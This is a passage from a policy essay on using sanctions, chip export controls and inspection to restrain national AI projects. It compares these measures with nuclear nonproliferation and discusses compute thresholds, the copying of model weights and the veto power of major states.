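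| What the host offers | Effect on fear of its intentions | Effect on the danger of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Some, while rivals are still unsure | None |
| Chips or other assets held abroad | More, if it would lose more than it could gain by attacking | None |
| AI that refuses to help attack other countries | Considerable, if rivals can verify it | None, or harmful if it makes the AI harder to correct |
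| Limits on training, with inspection | Considerable, because the host does not get the advantage | Considerable, if the limits are low enough |

Limits and inspection address fears of both the threat the host poses and the capability itself, but they require the host to give up much of what it wanted from the project. If a rival is frightened but the host's allies are not, the host might reasonably start with measures that require it to give up less. If its own allies are worried, promising good behaviour is probably the wrong response.

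### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Much of this reasoning assumes that governments would treat AI somewhat as they have treated nuclear weapons. On export controls, the comparison is stronger than it first appears. According to Belfield, each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three. For now, suppliers could therefore deny chips more effectively than they ever denied centrifuge parts.

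Other parts of the comparison with nuclear weapons are much weaker. Scher (2025) points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that governments own nuclear weapons, while private companies do most of the work on AI. A sender can therefore target the company instead of the state, as the United States did with the five Chinese firms in October 2026. The company may also resist its own government's attempts to give in to foreign pressure.

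AI development also has no agreed equivalent of a nuclear test, which is easy to define and hard to hide. A trigger law needs a defined act of that kind. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, since nobody knows how much further is safe. Proposed thresholds also differ widely. Belfield reports that governments had begun to settle on 10²⁶ operations as the point for closer scrutiny, a hundred times the level that the MIRI draft would ban.

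Any such threshold would also change over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A capability that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁴ after about four years at the slower rate, or little more than one year at the faster rate. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research as well as chips, although nuclear treaties have mostly avoided restricting research.

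The ease of copying software may be the most serious problem for sanctions. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a leading model, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a small portable drive. South Africa could dismantle its six bombs and let inspectors account for the material, but a host that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that no copy remained. Senders who objected to the capability could therefore never safely lift their sanctions, and the host would have less reason to comply. This makes sanctions over AI more likely to work before the host has trained the model than after. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, provided they had not already collected many untracked chips.

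Scher adds that one difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence makes agreement easier. A government that builds a nuclear weapon gains an advantage over its enemies, but one that builds a superintelligence it cannot control would be among the victims. If leaders came to believe this, they might stop without any threat of sanctions. But they would have to believe it while rivals were still building and their own companies expected enormous profits.

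The last difference is that the leading AI projects are in powerful states. In the nuclear cases, the United States usually imposed the sanctions, and most of its targets were weaker states. The United States and China, which host the leading AI projects, have UN Security Council vetoes, the two largest economies and much of the AI supply chain. A state that hosts a smaller and less dangerous project could therefore be much more likely to face sanctions than either of them.
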